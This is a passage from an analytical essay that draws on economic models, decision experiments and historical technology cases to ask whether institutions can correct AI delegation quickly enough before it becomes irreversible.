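A mistake about where the threshold is can matter less than it seems. If the change stayed reversible until AI made 80 percent of the decisions, there would be time for only one more doubling. With a 6-month doubling time, the correction would still be four months late. For the same reason, an institution that doesn't start paying attention until AI's share reaches 4 percent loses one doubling time in which it could have responded.

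No share can double forever, and growth usually slows as a technology spreads. If the ratio of AI decisions to human ones, rather than AI's share of the total, doubled every six months, the share would follow an S-shaped curve and reach 40 percent after about 30 months. A correction that takes 36 months would still come too late. Real doubling times and response times have to be measured, and there may be no single point at which a change becomes irreversible.

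### What waiting is worth

Going slower deprives people of the improvements AI would have brought. Two 1974 economics papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, worked out how to weigh such losses against the option value of waiting. They showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on the way, a positive average return isn't enough to justify going ahead, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

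Suppose AI would earn an office 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it will prove harmful in the second period, in which case the office loses 150 and earns nothing. The office finds out just before that period starts. If it adopts AI now and can't give it up, it can expect

10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 150) = 4.

If the office waits, and adopts AI only if it proves safe, it can expect 0.9 × 10 = 9. So waiting is better, even though adopting now would be profitable on average. If the office could adopt AI now and drop it after a warning, it could expect 10 + 9 = 19.

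These figures change if the warning comes too late.

| Choice | Expected value if the warning comes in time | Expected value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, able to stop | 19 | 10 |
| Adopt now, unable to stop | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 |

With no warning, using AI in the second period loses 6 on average. An office that can stop should therefore use it once and then give it up, and an office that has waited should never start. Waiting no longer has any value, because its only benefit came from what the office expected to learn. Being able to stop is still worth 6 (10 − 4), down from 15 (19 − 4).

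The office might instead take a small step by handing AI a tenth of its work, which it could never take back. If that were enough to reveal any harm, it could expect

1 + 9 − (0.1 × 15) = 8.5.

That is nearly as good as waiting for free information, and much better than adopting AI everywhere. But suppose the chance of noticing the harm equals the share of work that AI does. The pilot then has only a one-in-ten chance of revealing it. If the pilot reveals no harm, the office is still too worried to expand, so the pilot is worth only 0.4. If using AI is the only way to learn, the office's best first step would be to hand over more than 80 percent of the work. Small steps are therefore very good at exposing harms that appear at a small scale, but close to useless for other harms.

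Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, argues that when officials can reverse a policy, they should prefer uncertain policies, other things being equal, because they can drop the failures and keep the successes. In one example, an existing policy is worth $50 a period, while a new one costs $20 to introduce and is worth either $120 a period or nothing. Listokin gives the new policy a 60 percent chance of success. Even at 40 percent, it would be worth trying over two periods if officials could return to the old policy after a failure in the first, since they could expect a total of $106 instead of $100. If they could not return to the old policy, they could expect only $76.

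Listokin accepts that this advice reverses when policies can't be undone, but thinks policies are more reversible than people usually assume. That may be true of contract and corporate law, where several of the examples come from, because a legislature can restore an old rule. The claim is less convincing for an office that has let its experienced staff go.

### Waiting for news about AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some industries will then be unable to switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster will happen, but grows more confident that none will with each year that passes without one.

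An industry should switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth between one and five times an industry's output. Half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

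In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement also increases the potential damage. And when the future is going to be very rich anyway, a few years' delay gives up relatively little. The result depends on large damages, and it reverses if the damage is smaller than what the new technology produces.

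Their equations also imply that nobody should adopt the technology at first, when it is no better than the old one. With these numbers, the first industries would switch after about 18 years in the slower-growth case and about 9 in the faster one. After 20 years without a disaster, society would have lowered its estimate of the chance that one is coming from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

The best path in this model is gradual, but that doesn't support muddling through, because nobody in the model learns from taking small steps. Knowledge comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. An imaginary planner who knows all the odds finds the gradual path by solving the whole problem in advance, which is much closer to synoptic analysis than to anything Lindblom recommended.

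Firms in the model move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Social media companies, for example, could profit from AI-made disinformation even though it could be disastrous for democracy. Taxing every industry at the same rate would slow adoption but couldn't change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is lower. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle AI's risks in the best way for society.

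The dates deserve little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk from AI, to include lesser harms as well. They admit huge uncertainty about all these values. They note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) replaces the assumption that people learn just by waiting. In a simpler model with two periods, the chance of discovering a harm equals the extent to which people use AI in the first period, so a government that goes slowly is less likely to discover the harm.

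Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period and, with a probability of 35 percent, also does damage of 40. A government that adopted it everywhere would expect to lose 4 in the first period, but it would also find out for certain whether AI was harmful. If it could then stop using AI that proved harmful, it would expect to gain 6.5 in the second period. The expected total would be 2.5, so the information would be worth the expected loss in the first period.

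Gans compares this with "lab learning," in which researchers can discover harms without anyone adopting AI. The table shows how being able to learn changes how much AI a government should adopt at the start. Optimists expect AI to do more good than harm on average, and pessimists expect the opposite.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
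| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt less; pessimists don't change |

Without any prospect of learning, an optimist would adopt AI everywhere at once and a pessimist wouldn't adopt it at all. The chance to learn therefore gives the optimist a reason to hold off in some places and the pessimist a reason to try AI in some.

Which of the two ways of learning matters depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratories work well for products such as drugs, which behave much the same after they go on sale. They work less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but have broader effects once everyone uses it. In schools, AI might first make students harder to assess and less motivated, and later give them a personal source of help.

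This is a good argument against assuming that we always learn more by waiting, but a weaker argument for speed when the harm comes slowly. In Gans's model, people learn what happened in the first period before they choose again. If a harm takes fifteen years to appear, a government that adopts AI everywhere in the first year learns nothing useful about it until long afterwards. The harms that Kulveit and colleagues fear would also appear only after most organizations had delegated a great deal, and might be irreversible by then. Even an optimist should slow down under Gans's model when harms are both late to appear and irreversible.

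*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a newspaper-style article, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. This advice is hard to reconcile with a model in which a trial on 1 percent of the population has a 1 percent chance of finding anything, but it makes good sense for harms that a small trial can reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues model this kind of testing. As Gans describes their model, a regulator can keep the cost down by making the test as small as possible.

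Gans also considers spending to limit harm, such as on job retraining or better cyber-security. If adoption is reversible and people learn by using AI, such spending reduces the need to adopt AI quickly just to learn about its effects, because an undetected harm would do less damage. It also makes a given speed of adoption safer. If retraining programs can take 100,000 people a year and AI displaces 300,000, the other 200,000 have to wait, and some may leave the workforce for good. A country that could retrain more people could sensibly adopt AI faster.

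Some of the newest papers are about how fast companies should develop AI rather than how fast everyone else should adopt it. They include *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Slower development would give institutions more time, but by itself it wouldn't stop them from delegating more and more to the systems they already have.

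### Steering with a delay

The economic models mostly assume that people use information well once they have it. A mathematical example shows why this is hard when the information is old. Suppose an office removes a fixed fraction of an error every month but has to act on the error as it was some months ago. In the standard continuous version of this problem, what happens depends on

fraction corrected per month × delay in months.

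When the monthly correction rate multiplied by the delay in months is below about 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the office overshoots but eventually settles down. Above 1.57, each overcorrection is bigger than the last. An office that corrects 10 percent of the error a month can therefore cope with a delay of three months, but with a delay of eighteen months its corrections make the error worse.

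Halving the correction to 5 percent a month would allow twice the delay, so small corrections have an advantage. But they take longer, which is dangerous if the error will soon be impossible to fix.

John Sterman tested how people handle delays in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), using a board game about selling beer. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Orders and shipments each take about two weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and failing to deliver one on time costs a dollar.

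Customer demand changes only once in the game, rising from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week. Yet in the 11 games that Sterman analyzed, with 44 players, the retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week and the factories' at 32. Shortages turned into large surpluses. The average team's costs were about $2,000, roughly ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule.

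The players' main mistake was forgetting the beer they had already ordered. They saw an empty shelf and ordered more, then saw it still empty the next week and ordered again. By Sterman's estimate, they took account of only about a third of the beer on its way to them. Many then blamed the swings on the customers.

An office that delegates more work to AI before seeing the results of earlier delegation is in a similar position to the players in the beer game. The players can eventually count the beer that arrives, but the office may never find out which of its decisions led to a bad result.

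In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), Ernst Diehl and Sterman had people manage the inventory of a simulated firm, and varied the delays and the side effects of their decisions. As the delays got longer and the side effects stronger, people fell further short of the best possible result. In the harder versions, many would have done better to leave things alone.

These results are evidence that practice and common sense are not enough to cope with late feedback, but they don't show that nobody can cope with it. A short formula does well in the beer game because whoever writes it knows the delays and costs in advance. Governments can use formulas too, but they seldom know how long a policy will take to have an effect or what else it will change.

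### Adjusting to other people

Muddling through also requires people to adjust to one another. Knott, Miller and Verkuilen (2003), in *Adaptive incrementalism and complexity*, studied this with a game in which pairs of players act as rival producers. Each chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as their combined sales rise. Neither can see what the other is deciding, so they can rely only on their past dealings. The game resembles an example that Lindblom used in 1965.

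Knott and colleagues varied how risky a bad decision was and how uncertain players were about where a course of action would lead. The difference matters because people may take small steps for either reason. Someone who fears a serious mistake needs a way to undo it, while someone who can't predict a rival's reaction might benefit more from talking to the rival.

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg examined a harder problem, in which everyone in a group suffers if the group crosses a threshold. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, the last ten of which cost €1 each. If a group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

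Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. When groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely, cooperation collapsed and they almost always suffered the loss. Uncertainty about how much money they would lose made little difference.

Incentives explain most of this. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is on course to reach it exactly, one missing chip costs each student €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere in a range of 100, an extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the group but only about 15 cents to the student who pays €1 for the chip, so each student does better by keeping the chip.

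In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the tipping point could lie. Groups often cooperated when the range was narrow, but stopped once it passed a certain width. Better knowledge of the tipping point might therefore have no effect on behavior until it narrows the range enough, at which point the effect could be large.

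Companies and countries deciding how much to delegate to AI are more like the groups that failed, because nobody knows where any tipping points are and each shares the risk with everyone else. But governments, unlike the students, can write binding rules for companies within their borders and penalize countries that break an agreement.

### From students to governments

Laboratory subjects have little at stake and little time to learn. They are often students, but Sterman's players included business executives, who made the same kinds of mistakes. Governments employ specialists, collect statistics and can spend months on a decision. They also face elections, lobbying and staff turnover, which a game of an hour or two cannot reproduce.

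Bendor describes two traditions in research on people's limited powers of reasoning. One focuses on the mistakes people make in simple tasks, often in laboratories, and the other on how they manage reasonably well in very complicated ones. Aaron Wildavsky, who belonged to the second tradition, interviewed 160 people involved in federal budgeting and came away with some respect for how they coped. Bendor thinks researchers have to consider both the person's abilities and the demands of the task, so the same official might do well with an annual budget and badly with a policy whose effects take twenty years to appear.

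Experiments can show that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect. The beer game shows that a delay and a slightly careless ordering habit can produce a crisis without incompetent leaders or hidden interests. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments show that people can fail to prevent a loss they all know about and want to avoid. Neither experiment measures how likely a government is to fail in the same way.

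These games also leave out loss of control, since a player who makes a terrible decision in week ten has just as much authority in week eleven. If delegating to AI gradually takes away people's skills and bargaining power, each mistake could leave them less able to correct the next one. To test how players cope with that, an experimenter would have to take control away from them.

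## What budgets and hazardous technologies show about correction by trial and error

Budgets make it easy to see how steadily governments correct their course, because anyone can compare a program's funding from one year to the next. Hazardous technologies show what happens when mistakes are more dangerous and their effects take longer to appear.

### The shape of budget changes

Early scholars of budgeting such as Wildavsky expected annual changes to be small, because officials start from last year's figure and give each agency a roughly fair share of any increase. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, turned this into a statistical test. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* notes that political scientists usually test theories by comparing averages. This test instead examines how the sizes of the changes are distributed.

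In the simplest version of incrementalism,

this year's budget = last year's budget + an adjustment.

The adjustment depends on many things, such as prices, the number of claimants and the skill of lobbyists. When many separate influences add up and none dominates, the central limit theorem implies that the totals will follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most changes are modest and extreme ones are very rare. The typical American program has grown by about 4 percent a year since 1947, but steady growth moves the middle of the curve without changing its shape.

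Jones and Baumgartner plotted the annual percentage changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. Compared with a bell curve, the distribution had far more very small changes, far more very large ones and fewer moderate ones. Other researchers have found similar distributions in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

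Political scientists use the term punctuated equilibrium for this pattern of long periods of little change interrupted by bursts of rapid change. Baumgartner and Jones took the term from the paleontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who used it in 1972 for fossil species that barely changed for millions of years and were then quickly replaced by new ones. Howlett and Cashore (2007) write that small adaptations and revolutionary changes are typically linked in this pattern, so a government that changes a policy in small steps for twenty years may then overturn it the next year.

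### Why officials wait and then lurch

Jones and Baumgartner explain the pattern mainly by limited attention. Policy-makers receive far more information than they can use. Ideally they would combine many signals, giving more weight to the reliable ones, and adjust policy a little whenever the total changed. In practice they tend to focus on one signal and neglect the rest until something forces them to look. For example, American officials had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until the media published photographs of the abuse.

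Jones and Baumgartner used a simple simulation to show how this can change the shape of the results. They generated 10,000 values for each of five artificial signals. When they weighted the signals equally, the totals came close to a bell curve. When they gave one signal 80 percent of the weight and the others 5 percent each, the totals had a sharper peak and more extreme values. Kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for much of the variation, was 2.94 with equal weights and 5.65 with unequal weights. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

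Institutions add to the problem because hearings, votes and vetoes make it harder to act. In another simulation, a government responds fully only when the pressure on it passes a threshold, and whatever it ignores carries over to the next period. Strong friction raised the kurtosis to about 371, and the kurtosis returned to 3 when Jones and Baumgartner removed the friction.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for trial and error. Suppose a problem adds one unit of error every month and an agency acts only when twelve units have built up. It does nothing for eleven months and then corrects everything at once. Over ten years it corrects an average of one unit a month, the same as an agency that acts every month. But if the damage becomes permanent at ten units, the agency that waits will always act too late to prevent it.

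Institutional response time therefore depends on how much attention a problem gets. An estimate based on the last crisis, when everybody was paying attention, will be much too short for a problem that nobody has noticed. The early signs that an office has delegated too much to AI would probably be weak and scattered, such as a few more appeals and slightly fewer experienced staff, and officials are especially likely to ignore signs like these.

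### What is left of Lindblom's account

Although Jones and Baumgartner call incrementalism "thoroughly discredited," they conclude that "the incrementalists got it right but told only half the story." The tall peak in the middle of their chart shows an even stronger tendency to leave things nearly as they are than the incrementalists had claimed. But they think the incrementalists missed that ignored information accumulates and eventually produces a sudden, large change.

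Michael Howlett and Andrea Migone defended Lindblom on this ground in *Charles Lindblom Is Alive and Well and Living in Punctuated Equilibrium Land* (2011). They argued that the newer theory had absorbed incrementalism rather than replaced it, since explaining the long quiet periods still requires something like Lindblom's account. Incrementalism may also soon return after a burst. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, large departures from existing policy are hard to carry out and often give way to small steps once administrators take over.

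This is a good defense of Lindblom's description of government but a weaker defense of his advice. Atkinson points out that incrementalism implies at least some change, and that Lindblom said little about doing nothing. A half-percent budget increase may follow a careful review or no review at all, and both cases add to the same peak. In 1990 Lindblom himself compared public enlightenment to a train that makes all its stops but "arrives at each stop late."

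The statistics are also weaker evidence than Jones and Baumgartner suggest. They had to pool many programs because no single program had enough years of data, and mixing steady programs with volatile ones produces extreme values even if each program follows a bell curve. Suppose the annual changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points in half the programs and 10 in the other half. The pooled kurtosis is then about 5.6, almost the same as in the simulation where one signal dominated. Pensions and disaster relief probably differ by more than that. So the shape of the chart alone can't show that limited attention is the cause.

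It does show that governments don't make modest adjustments everywhere and every year. Budgets should be one of the easier places to make steady corrections, because somebody has to decide on them each year even without a crisis, while most laws and regulations stay in force until someone takes the trouble to change them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting is worse when it also makes correction harder. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, businesses, habits and other technologies depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

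Leaded gasoline, for example, went on sale in 1923, when a government could have stopped it without much trouble. Some health experts warned against it within two years, but nobody could yet show widespread harm. By the 1970s, carmakers had designed engines around it and refineries had organized their production to supply it. The United States began phasing it out that decade and didn't finish until 1996.

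Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma, so he concentrated on keeping technologies easy to correct. He favored decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and at little expense, and whose harm is small and soon undone. This is close to Lindblom's view, except that Collingridge wanted people to check whether small steps were correctable instead of expecting them to be. For an office, signing a cheap twenty-year contract could be a very small step and still fail Collingridge's test, because it is hard to reverse.

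*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that researchers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma without engaging with Collingridge's work in much depth. Presenting the dilemma without Collingridge's remedy makes control sound hopeless. The difficulty is common, but people can sometimes get around it by testing a technology early or finding a cheap substitute late.

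### Making mistakes survivable

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse worked for Lindblom at Yale and dedicated a book to him. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite some close calls. Lowrance observed in *And Grappling With Its Risks* that the book first came out in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Morone and Woodhouse had expected to find that regulators had botched the job. Instead they found a "surprisingly intelligent process," though often an incomplete one.

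Pesticides came closest to plain trial and error. In the 1870s American beekeepers noticed that newly introduced sprays were harming their bees. Entomologists tested this by enclosing a tree and bees in netting and spraying the tree, and by the 1890s agricultural experts were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. Damage to the soil took much longer to correct. Some farmers warned about it early, but crops improved right away, so people kept spraying. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards contained more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and young trees struggled to survive. Good evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

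Morone and Woodhouse concluded that these delays had slowed learning without preventing it, and that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation earlier. That seems fair for pesticides, but learning this way required the damage to stay bearable in the meantime. They were cautious about chemicals in general, because cancer can take twenty to thirty years to appear and industry had produced about ten times as many synthetic chemicals between 1965 and 1985 as in all of history before that.

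In their view, trial and error works well under two conditions: mistakes must do only bearable harm, and clear feedback must arrive fairly soon. When a technology doesn't meet these conditions, regulators need precautions. Morone and Woodhouse found five in use, at least in part:

- protecting people against the worst outcome
- erring on the side of caution
- testing for harm instead of waiting for it
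- deciding which risks to study first
- learning from experience

As regulators learn more, they can tighten or loosen the original rules.

The best example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg proposed putting DNA from an animal tumor virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the experiment could cause an epidemic, and Berg canceled it. In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a halt to the most worrying experiments, and researchers complied voluntarily. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health banned six kinds of experiment and set safety rules for the rest. Laboratories had to contain the organisms physically and use bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab.

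Researchers then tested the danger. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the usual laboratory bacteria, and the bacteria all died within days. In a test meant to produce something dangerous, scientists put a virus's DNA into the bacteria and gave them to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus alone. The agency relaxed its rules four times between 1978 and 1982, and by then it no longer banned any category of experiment.

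The regulators started with strict controls and loosened them in small steps, so most of the protection was still there if an early step turned out to be a mistake. They also learned about the danger before a large industry depended on the research, and so avoided Collingridge's dilemma.

Some critics thought the scientists had played down the risks to avoid outside control, and the agency that wrote the rules also funded the research. Morone and Woodhouse don't find the charge of bias persuasive, but accept that the testing could have been more thorough and the rules relaxed more slowly. A larger limitation is that few technologies are so easy to test. Researchers can find out in days whether bacteria survive in someone's gut, but no laboratory test can show what happens when a whole profession stops practicing its skills.

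### Reactors that outgrew their safeguards

Nuclear regulators also began cautiously. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, approved a remote site in the Idaho desert for testing reactors. When General Electric wanted to build a reactor in a more populated area near Schenectady, New York, its scientists proposed enclosing the whole plant in a gas-tight steel sphere. Regulators assumed that designers and operators would make mistakes, and relied on distance and strong containment buildings to protect the public when they did.

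This worked while reactors were small. In the early 1960s the largest in operation produced 200 megawatts. Utilities then began ordering much bigger ones.

| Year of order | Reactors | Size compared with the largest in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 3 | Two to three times |
| 1965 | 7 | Three to five times |
| 1966 | 21 | Six times |

Utilities were committing themselves to new reactor designs before they had seen how the previous ones ran. A utility ordered the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey in December 1963. Utilities ordered 28 larger reactors in 1965 and 1966, but Oyster Creek didn't begin commercial operation until December 1969.

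With larger reactors, the containment building was also no longer a dependable safeguard. If a big reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling failed, the core might melt through its steel vessel and then through the floor of the building. Engineers suggested stronger buildings and a water-cooled "core catcher," but nobody could guarantee that these would work. In 1967 the commission decided to rely mainly on preventing meltdowns.

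The new approach made regulation much harder. Regulators had been able to concentrate on whether a building would withstand the worst plausible accident, but now they had to consider every sequence of failures that might cause one, and somebody could always think of another. They ordered repeated changes, even to plants already running or half built. A reactor due to open in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labor per kilowatt to build, while government studies projected 8.5 hours for one due in the early 1980s and 13 to 18 for one due in the middle of the decade. Safety changes were only part of the reason for the increase, but they cost far more than they would have if designers had known about them before construction began.

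The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tested the strategy. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off water to one of the plant's two cooling loops. A relief valve then stuck open, though the instruments showed that it had closed. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency supply, but the water was boiling away. They took more than two hours to realize their mistake, and by then part of the core had been destroyed.

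The containment building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the fuel. People living within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1 percent of what they got from natural sources in a year. Morone and Woodhouse reasonably took this as evidence that reactors could withstand a remarkable number of mistakes. But regulators hadn't foreseen the sequence of events in the accident. They had concentrated on dramatic failures, such as a break in the largest pipe, and paid too little attention to stuck valves and confused operators. By the time they learned this, about 70 reactors were already running in the United States.

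The reactor program therefore avoided a public health disaster but was a poor example of learning by small steps. Each new reactor could seem only somewhat larger than the last, but the increase in size removed the protection that had made mistakes tolerable. An office that gives AI more and more of its cases can lose a safeguard in the same way, as it loses the staff who could take those cases back.

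### Ozone: late feedback and a large step

Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators since the 1930s and in spray cans since the Second World War. CFCs seemed unusually safe because they don't burn and hardly react with anything. That stability also lets them survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation.

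Waiting for direct evidence of ozone loss would have been a bad strategy. CFCs can take ten years to reach the upper atmosphere, and ozone naturally varies by as much as 25 percent from day to day. Most scientists thought they couldn't be sure of any loss until it reached about 5 percent. So researchers tested the theory in parts. They sent up balloons to see whether CFCs were reaching the right height and breaking down there, and used ultraviolet lamps to check that the chemicals released chlorine. The researchers had the kind of theory that Goodin and Waldner argued people need in order to know what to look for before harm appears.

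The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 but allowed the chemicals in refrigerators, where they were harder to replace. Morone and Woodhouse thought this was a sensible way to buy time. But the ban was a rather small step for a global problem, since most European countries didn't follow.

Better science then made the danger look smaller. The US National Research Council estimated in 1979 that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 16.5 percent of the ozone. It lowered the estimate to between 6 and 12 percent in 1982, and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1983. CFC sales began to rise again. Someone adjusting policy to each new estimate would have relaxed it at the wrong time. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third in the southern spring, which none of the models had predicted.

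In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. A year earlier, Morone and Woodhouse had written that the necessary international cooperation was "improbable." In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

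The treaty was a large step, but governments also designed it for repeated correction. It requires them to review the science at least every four years and lets them speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty. This resembles Etzioni's combination of one fundamental decision with many smaller ones. It also fits punctuated equilibrium, because years of modest action ended in a burst of change. That burst was useful partly because scientists had spent thirteen years working out what was wrong.

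Governments also had an easier task than they would with many other technologies, because a small number of companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes. American sales came to only $400 million to $450 million a year in the mid-1970s. Morone and Woodhouse also studied global warming, where scientists had warned of late and possibly irreversible harm but no government had done more than pay for research. Fossil fuels were part of almost everything people did. The comparison suggests that late feedback is less of an obstacle when few people depend on what has to change.

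Even this success came late. A 2022 international scientific assessment estimated that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066, almost eighty years after the treaty.

### The flash crash

American investors had only minutes to find their mistake on May 6, 2010, while the operators at Three Mile Island had hours. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm set a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of large companies, worth about $4.1 billion. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, described what happened in a joint report that September.

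The firm had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The firm had treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, which was wrong for those few minutes.

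The Dow Jones index of thirty large companies fell by almost 1,000 points, to around 9 percent below the previous day's close. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers then returned, and the contract's price began to recover. Some individual shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000, but most prices were close to normal by three o'clock. Exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier ones, but people who had sold at half price got nothing back.

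Nobody could have supervised the programs' decisions one at a time. The five-second pause worked because people had decided in advance when the machines should stop. The United States had adopted a rule for halting the whole stock market after the crash of 1987, but prices didn't fall far enough to trigger it.

On June 10 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved five-minute trading halts for S&P 500 shares whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Regulators made this correction sixteen weeks before the joint report came out. They were wise not to wait for a full diagnosis, since people were still arguing about the causes in 2015, when US authorities accused a British trader of contributing to the crash by manipulating the market.

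Regulators also had to refine the halts by trial and error. In 2012 they approved a new system of price limits for individual shares and lowered the trigger for stopping the whole market to a 7 percent fall. On August 24, 2015, the price limits caused nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in funds that trade like shares. Traders had trouble working out what a fund was worth when they couldn't trade some of the shares it held. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide rule halted trading four times.

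Automatic halts suit stock markets unusually well. An exchange measures prices continuously, can stop all trading in a contract at once, and loses little by waiting five seconds. Automatic triggers for AI would need something equally measurable. When an unemployment office starts wrongly denying claims, no price drops within seconds to reveal the error, and people may miss rent payments if the office stops deciding claims while it investigates.

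### What a handful of cases can prove

These cases can't show how often trial and error succeeds, because nobody picked them at random. Writers tend to choose technologies that became famous for a disaster or an impressive escape from one. Morone and Woodhouse recognized that America's good record might partly reflect luck or harm that hadn't appeared yet. If each of their five technologies had an independent 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, there would still be about a one in six chance that all five avoided it (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

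The Montreal Protocol disproves the claim that governments can never take a large, coordinated step before most of the harm has occurred, but one case can't show how likely they are to do it again. To estimate that, we would have to list dangerous technologies before knowing how each had turned out, and then follow all of them.

Morone and Woodhouse also left out some of the harms that matter most for AI delegation. They studied physical dangers from civilian technology in the United States and explicitly set aside social effects, such as unemployment caused by industrial robots. They show that regulators can keep a reactor from poisoning people nearby, but this is weak evidence that anyone would notice people gradually losing influence over their institutions. Reactors and pesticides also didn't reduce people's ability to decide what to do about them.

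Their claim that there had been no catastrophe depends on what counts as one. They said they were concerned with threats that could kill thousands of people a year. Asbestos, which they mention several times, meets that standard. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, killed more than 2,400 Americans in 1999 and a similar number in 2015. Because the victims died one at a time, most of them decades after breathing in the fibers, it was easy to look at the record in 1986 and see no disaster.

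## How fast AI delegation grows and how fast institutions respond

Researchers can already compare how fast AI delegation grows with how fast institutions respond, but the data are uneven. They know a lot about what AI systems can do and when laws took effect. They know much less about how many decisions people have handed over to AI, which matters most for the comparison.

### What AI agents can do

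METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish. It uses mostly software tasks and works out how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks it completes 50% of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 197 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days from 2023 on. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's slightly later estimate of 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158. At that rate, the time horizon grows roughly sevenfold a year, with a range of about fivefold to elevenfold.

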